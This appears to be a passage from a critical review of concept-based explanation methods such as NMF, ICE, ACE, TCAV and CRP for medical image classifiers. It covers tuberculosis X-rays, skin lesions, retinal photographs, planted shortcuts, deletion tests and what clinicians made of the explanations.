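A concept can appear in the expected part of an image, match a clinical finding, affect the classifier's prediction or help a doctor without doing all four. In a tuberculosis classifier, a concept might lie at the top of the lungs only because the network detects collarbones. Another might match cavities well but have a weight of zero for tuberculosis. Even if the classifier relies on cavities, a doctor who has already noticed the cavity gains nothing from seeing it marked. Studies of NMF on medical images have mostly tested whether a classifier depends on the concepts, or how accurate it remains when it uses only them. For location and clinical meaning, they largely rely on selected pictures.

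### Topics in lungs and skin lesions

Sizikova, Vendrow and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Automatic Infectious Disease Classification Analysis with Concept Discovery*, applied Deep Feature Factorization to classifiers for two infectious diseases and added an option to use labels. Their extended method, NMFx, minimises

‖A − SP‖² + λ‖Y − SB‖², with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

Y has one row per position and one column per class, with a 1 for the image's class and zeros elsewhere. B is a small table that predicts these labels from the concept scores, and λ sets how much weight the labels get. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary NMF. The labels apply to whole images, so even the healthy skin in a photograph of monkeypox is labelled "monkeypox".

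This term uses labels supplied by people, whereas FACE's extra term uses the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier mistakes herpes for monkeypox, the labels pull the concepts towards the correct diagnosis and away from whatever misled the classifier. This makes the concepts less useful for explaining errors, although they may make more medical sense.

Sizikova and colleagues used TBX11K, a public collection of chest X-rays, to explain a VGG-16 network for tuberculosis. The network's last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels at each position. They show three concepts, which they call topics. One covers the upper lungs, which tuberculosis affects disproportionately. Another covers the lower and central parts of the chest, which the disease sometimes affects, and the third lies outside the lungs. The topics appeared in similar places in different patients.

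Sizikova and colleagues conclude that the concepts match where doctors would look for disease. They give examples of this agreement but don't measure it, since no doctors rated the topics or outlined the disease for comparison. The topics' locations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because patients stand in much the same position for every chest X-ray, so the images are aligned, like the faces in Lee and Seung's experiment. A factorisation that merely separated the upper lungs, the lower lungs and everything else would produce the same three topics for healthy people. To connect the upper-lung topic with tuberculosis, we would need to know whether its score is higher in patients with the disease and whether deleting it lowers the classifier's output.

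The monkeypox experiment used 356 images of monkeypox and 345 of other skin conditions, with an EfficientNet-B3 network. To guard against shortcuts, doctors chose comparison images that resembled monkeypox, such as herpes and syphilis, and the researchers cropped out clothing, jewellery and tattoos. The two sets also had similar proportions of age groups, skin types and body parts. The topics centred on the lesions in the monkeypox images, but were smaller and more scattered in the others. Lesions can occur anywhere on the skin, so a fixed layout can't explain this result as it might for the lungs, but the evidence is still a visual impression from a few examples.

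Sizikova and colleagues also compared NMFx with two other concept methods on about 30% of TBX11K and found that NMFx highlighted larger and more consistently placed regions. Consistency is useful, but larger regions are not clearly better, because a sign of disease may occupy a small part of the lung.

### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Zhang and Miller, who co-developed ICE, later helped turn it into a diagnostic aid. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) argue in *Visual Evaluative AI* that a tool should not begin by recommending an answer. In their web application for skin lesions, the user uploads an image and picks one of seven diagnoses. The application then shows evidence for and against that diagnosis. Each piece of evidence is an ICE concept, marked in the image and illustrated by five training images.

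The application measures each concept with a weight of evidence, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

w_i = ln(P(s_i | diagnosis) / P(s_i | other diagnoses))

If a concept's score in the image is four times as likely in melanoma as in the other conditions, its weight is ln 4 = 1.39. If another concept's score is half as likely, its weight is ln 0.5 = −0.69. Together they double the odds of melanoma, because 4 × 0.5 = 2.

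This addition assumes that the concepts are independent once the diagnosis is known, which NMF doesn't guarantee. If two concepts respond to the same dark pigment, a ratio of 4 counts twice and becomes 16.

The weights also mean something different from those in ICE. Le and colleagues replace the classifier's last layer with the weight-of-evidence model, so a positive weight means that the concept is typical of melanoma in the training images, not that the original classifier treated it as evidence for melanoma. The new model depends on the concepts because its last layer receives nothing else, but this doesn't show that the original classifier depended on them.

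Le and colleagues tested the approach with eight concepts on the 10,015 images of HAM10000. They compared it with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which uses directions for 12 named signs, such as "atypical pigment network". They learned these directions from labelled examples in another data set, much as TCAV does. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). A higher score is better.

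| Network | Original | ICE | ICE with weight of evidence | Named signs | Named signs with weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 64.2 | 73.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 74.1 |

The test set had only 140 images, 20 per diagnosis, and the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 10 points across 20 random seeds, so differences of a point or two mean little. Eight unnamed concepts still clearly preserve most of the performance of 2,048 channels. The named signs did worse with their original linear classifier, perhaps because the network uses information that the 12 signs don't cover, or because 50 positive examples per sign were too few. Most of the gap disappeared when weights of evidence were used instead.

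These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to the original network. Le and colleagues ran no user study and left gathering medical experts' opinions to future work, so it is unknown whether the application improves diagnoses.

### Matching concepts to clinical signs

A doctor will want to know whether an unnamed concept corresponds to something in a textbook. Hossain and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring patches and named the concepts in their graph-based model themselves, using terms such as "pigment-pattern-like" and "lesion-boundary-like". In a melanoma, the most important concept lay on an irregular pigment network at the centre of the lesion. In a benign mole, the dominant concept lay along the lesion's edge and on the skin beside it. The model had classified both images correctly.

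Hossain and colleagues could have measured how well their concepts match clinical signs without recruiting doctors. One of their data sets, Derm7pt, includes labels for the signs in the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to detect melanoma. Comparing each concept's scores in images with and without a given sign would show whether any concept tracks it. They instead used the data set to test diagnosis. Their model achieved an AUC of 0.868 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.730 to 0.856 for six earlier models that learned from labelled concepts and 0.886 for a seventh. The earlier figures come from the original papers, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that using concepts without names need not reduce accuracy much.

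In the French study *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, Defresne, Coutier and colleagues (2024) used the checklist labels to test concepts chosen in advance, with TCAV rather than NMF. They learned a direction for each of the seven signs from the labelled lesions, using an EfficientNet-B4 trained on an internal collection of 104,000 images. All seven signs had scores near 1 for melanoma and counted against classifying a lesion as a benign mole.

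I am a little wary of how uniform these results are, although they appear to agree very well with dermatology. Lesions with suspicious signs are more often melanomas, so all seven directions may partly capture the same general difference between benign and malignant lesions. Training the directions on melanomas alone would help separate the signs from the diagnosis.

Another result in the paper fits this suspicion. Defresne and colleagues kept the encoder and trained new heads to recognise the individual signs, but the average accuracy was only 74% to 76%. When they diagnosed lesions by applying the checklist's scoring rule to the predicted signs, the best version was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the original model. They suggest that the data set of 1,011 images may have been too small. Whatever the reason, a high TCAV score did not mean that the network could reliably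 detect a sign.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* supplies the clinical terms before the factorisation. It applies its language-anchored method to a network that sorts retinal photographs into five classes, and uses BiomedCLIP, a medical counterpart of CLIP, to locate concepts such as "bright exudate flecks". In a patient with age-related macular degeneration, the concept "drusen-like structures" fell on yellow deposits near the optic disc. An ophthalmologist would hope to see this, because drusen are a hallmark of the disease. But this is one image, and no ophthalmologists rated the maps. The network's balanced accuracy, the average over the five classes, was only 0.755, and familiar medical terms could easily make such a classifier look more competent than it is.

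In tissue images, *CLEAR-HPV* (2026) compared discovered concepts between groups of patients instead of in single pictures. It divided slides of head and neck tumours into tiles, assigned the tiles to ten concepts and computed the share of each slide that each concept covered. After these shares were weighted by the model's attention to each tile, tumours with human papillomavirus (HPV) had more of a concept showing basaloid, non-keratinising tissue, while those without the virus had more of a keratinising one. This links a named tissue pattern to both the diagnosis and the model's attention, although attention to a tile doesn't prove that the prediction depends on that pattern.

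### When the classifier disagrees with doctors

Scoring explanations only by their agreement with doctors would be a mistake. A classifier may use the wrong evidence, and a faithful explanation should then show that evidence, even if doctors disagree with it.

Kim and colleagues met this problem when they applied TCAV to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Their network graded the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe), and they discussed the results with one medical expert. At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the findings that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. At level 1, it gave a fairly high score to aneurysms, which doctors associate with a higher level. This would have lowered TCAV's score on a measure of medical plausibility. But the network often graded level 1 as level 2, so the high score for aneurysms probably reflected a real error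 by the network.

Deletion tests avoid this problem because they don't use medical opinion. On the retinal photographs in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, the language-anchored method scored 0.954 on deletion, FACE 0.863, CRAFT 0.850 and ICE 0.455. All four methods scored 0.98 on insertion and preserved at least 99% of the labels, so only deletion distinguished them. The paper attributes its method's lead to the signs of eye disease being small and localised. The method's deletion score was much lower on skin lesions.

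Hossain and colleagues' ranking also beat a random order on all three collections of skin lesions. Lower is better here.

| Data set | Deletion in order of importance | Deletion in random order |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.767 | 0.872 |
| PH2 | 0.742 | 0.899 |
| Derm7pt | 0.611 | 0.770 |

Results varied a great deal between images, with a standard deviation of 0.26 on PH2. A deletion test can show that a classifier depends on a concept, but not whether it should depend on it. For example, a ruler that happens to lie beside most malignant moles would also pass the test.

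### Shortcuts

Medical data contain many such shortcuts. Defresne and colleagues covered 70% of each skin image with a box that hid the whole lesion, then trained and tested a new network on what was left. Its accuracy was 35%, against 17.8% for guessing according to the class frequencies. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.92 for the network trained with the lesions visible. The surroundings therefore contain clues to the diagnosis. This doesn't prove that the original network used them, but it makes any concept that covers the surrounding skin worth investigating.

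The best way to test whether concepts expose shortcuts is to plant a shortcut in the data. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) did this with ACE on microscope images of skin tissue in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*. In one experiment, they drew a small red square in the corner of every image that contained cancer. The network reached 100% accuracy, and one of ACE's concepts consisted of patches with the red square, which anyone could see had nothing to do with biology.

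A subtler experiment combined melanoma slides from one collection with other skin cancers from another, without correcting the differences in staining and scanning. The network again reached 100%. ACE found one significant concept, and all its patches came from the same collection. Sauter and colleagues confirmed this by listing each patch's source, but admit that the shared source might be hard to recognise by eye. A heatmap was even less helpful. It highlighted the lower edge of the image, because heatmaps cannot show well a property that affects every pixel.

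Two other faults were harder to tell apart. Halving the number of tumour samples in training shifted ACE's concepts from cancerous to non-cancerous tissue, and so did leaving out slides with a particular layer of the skin. The charts of concept importance looked alike for both faults, so a user could tell that something was wrong but not which fault had caused it.

Sauter and colleagues didn't test a shortcut that depends on location, because ACE displays its patches without showing where in the image they came from. CRAFT's crops have the same limitation unless they are shown with its concept maps. ICE's maps should do better, since they show position directly.

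ACE's grey filling also caused problems, as its critics had feared. At first the network treated the outline of the segments as a sign of cancer, which made the concepts meaningless. Training the network on images with random grey patches solved the problem, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier that is already trained.

ACE's concepts also suggested a problem that had not been planted. A network that distinguished melanoma from other skin cancers appeared to rely on the tissue around the cell nuclei. This tissue resembled an infiltration of immune cells, which can occur in both kinds of cancer. The network's test AUC of 0.991 did not reveal this problem.

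Planting faults is a strong design because the right answer is known. The weakness is that the researchers who planted the faults also inspected the concepts, so they knew what to look for. A pathologist who had not heard of the red square would surely notice it, but might well miss the staining. Giving the same concepts to pathologists who don't know which networks are faulty would settle whether they can find the faults.

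Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, tested a suspected shortcut by editing images. They trained a ResNet-152 to separate normal endoscopy images from those with polyps, ulcers and other abnormalities. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which makes heatmaps for single channels, suggested that the network treated medical instruments as evidence that the patient was healthy. Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose from 94.9% to 96.7%.

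A pasted instrument may hide part of a polyp, which could explain some of the fall but is less likely to explain the rise. TCAV had found no significant effect of instruments, so it missed a shortcut that another concept method found. CRP also linked the "abnormal" class to images with black edges and text, and to instruments marked with the number 20.

None of the work discussed so far tests ICE or CRAFT as directly on medical images, but such a test would be easy to run. NMF should recover a coloured patch that appears only beside malignant lesions as a clean concept, because the patch adds the same pattern to the activations each time. A patch that appears only beside benign lesions would be a harder test, because the network can learn to use its absence, as in Hesse and colleagues' experiment.

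### Size and degree

Many clinical findings vary by degree. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that the texture or shape of a structure needs a continuous scale. It describes regression concept vectors, a method that looks for the direction along which a measurement, such as the area of cell nuclei, increases, instead of separating images with a concept from images without it. In a network that detects tumours in lymph nodes, features such as area and contrast were mostly present in the early layers, whereas ICE and CRAFT usually work at late ones.

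NMF scores are continuous, which seems like an advantage over TCAV's labelled examples, but a single score for a whole image mixes a concept's size with its strength. Suppose a "dark pigment" concept scores 1 at ten of the 49 positions in one image, 2 at five positions in another, and 0 elsewhere. Both images average 10/49, or about 0.20, although the first lesion covers twice the area. ICE's grid of scores preserves this difference at a coarse resolution, but CRAFT's pooled score loses it. A classifier head that averages the activations loses it too, so a network with such a head has to encode size in some other way if it uses size at all.

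Preparing the images can also remove information about size. ACE usually enlarges the segments, but Sauter and colleagues skipped this step because cell size matters in histopathology.

### Rare signs and small collections

With a low rank, NMF can miss a rare finding, however important it is. For example, 50 retinal images with 49 positions each have 2,450 positions in total. If a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, appears at ten of these positions and adds a pattern of length 5 to the activations, leaving it out of the factorisation adds 10 × 25 = 250 to the squared error. A slight variation in the background adds a pattern of length only 0.5 at the other 2,440 positions, but leaving that out adds 2,440 × 0.25 = 610. If there is room for one more concept, it will therefore represent the background variation.

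Raising the rank helps but makes the explanation longer. In Le and colleagues' experiments with ResNeXt-50, ICE's F1 score was 63.7 with five concepts but matched the original network's from about seven. The first five evidently lacked something that the diagnosis needed. But checking accuracy is not enough to choose the rank, because the average over all the images wouldn't reveal the loss of a sign that occurs in very few of them.

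Small findings cause trouble even when a person supplies the concept, as in TCAV. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) notes that abnormalities in retinal photographs can be small and unevenly distributed, so it tested TCAV both with full images and with everything around the finding hidden. The masking required outlines of six kinds of finding. Such outlines would be equally useful for checking whether any NMF concept's map covers the microaneurysms.

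Data are also scarce for the diseases where explanations would be most valuable. HAM10000 has only 75 images of dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. Le and colleagues set aside 20 for testing, which left at most 55 for training. They then randomly altered and resampled images to bring every class to 1,000 training samples. Concepts from such a set may look consistent only because many examples are versions of the same photograph.

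The number of concepts is also hard to determine. On the same HAM10000 images, Hossain and colleagues' rule for choosing the rank gave nine concepts for ResNet-50, 16 for DenseNet-201 and six for MobileNet-V2. Different networks may well use different evidence, but a dermatologist could reasonably ask why one explanation of the same moles has six concepts and another has 16.

### What doctors make of explanations

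Storås and colleagues sent a questionnaire about their explanations to five experienced gastroenterologists who also knew something about machine learning. It covered Grad-CAM heatmaps, TCAV scores and CRP heatmaps, as well as maps that group similar predictions and show a typical image for each group, and tables that list the concepts behind each group.

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Positive for developers only |
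|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CRP heatmaps | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Maps of typical images | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tables of concepts | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The doctors largely agreed about what the groups of images represented, and recognised most of them as specific findings, conditions or parts of the anatomy. This is better evidence of clinical meaning than names chosen by the researchers. The doctors disagreed about which explanation they wanted. One preferred Grad-CAM, another the tables of concepts, and a third would choose between Grad-CAM and CRP depending on the task. A fourth wanted a combination, and the fifth wanted no explanations during a procedure. Most thought a single, simple explanation was best. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for the clinic but can help developers, and they had found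 the instrument shortcut through this kind of use.

Some of the complaints would also apply to ICE and CRAFT. CRP produces one heatmap per concept, and several doctors found the extra information a barrier. An NMF explanation with eight or ten concepts would be even longer. One doctor also warned that an explanation could reduce trust in a correct prediction if the network relied on something a doctor would not. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether any explanation changed a diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about actual benefit.

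The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies in which clinicians evaluated concept-based explanations, and described the results as promising. In the largest study, 46 participants at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality to be useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists said they preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones, a clearer verdict than that of the five in Storås and colleagues' study.

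The review's most interesting comparison is between studies of explanations for prostate MRI. Ten radiologists rated heatmap-style explanations poorly, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places, and a companion study with ten participants found no improvement in detecting lesions. In another study, seven participants used interactive concept-based explanations, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of a standard risk score. The review's inference that the type of explanation matters is plausible, but the studies had different designs and very few participants, and interactivity may have helped as much as the concepts did.

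Concept-based explanations are still unusual in medical imaging. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) survey about 409 studies of brain images and note that medical imaging studies more commonly explain single predictions than a model's general behaviour. ICE and CRAFT first find concepts for a whole class, so a radiologist would have to learn what the concepts mean before using them on a patient. None of the clinician studies described here measured how long that takes.

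In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) measured sonographers' performance as well as their opinions. The sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images in three stages, and in the last they saw both a model's prediction and its explanation. The explanations compared the image with typical examples rather than using NMF. The sonographers were divided on how useful the explanations were. Nicolson found that explanations could reduce trust and performance when they didn't match how the sonographers made their own decisions.

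Doctors may lose trust in a network when its explanation doesn't match their own reasoning. This is a problem for concept methods, because the explanations that reveal a shortcut are the least likely to match. Losing trust is right if the network relies on an instrument or a stain, but a mistake if it has found a valid sign that doctors don't use. A useful trial of ICE or CRAFT would therefore include both kinds of case, and compare doctors who see only the prediction with doctors who also see the concepts.
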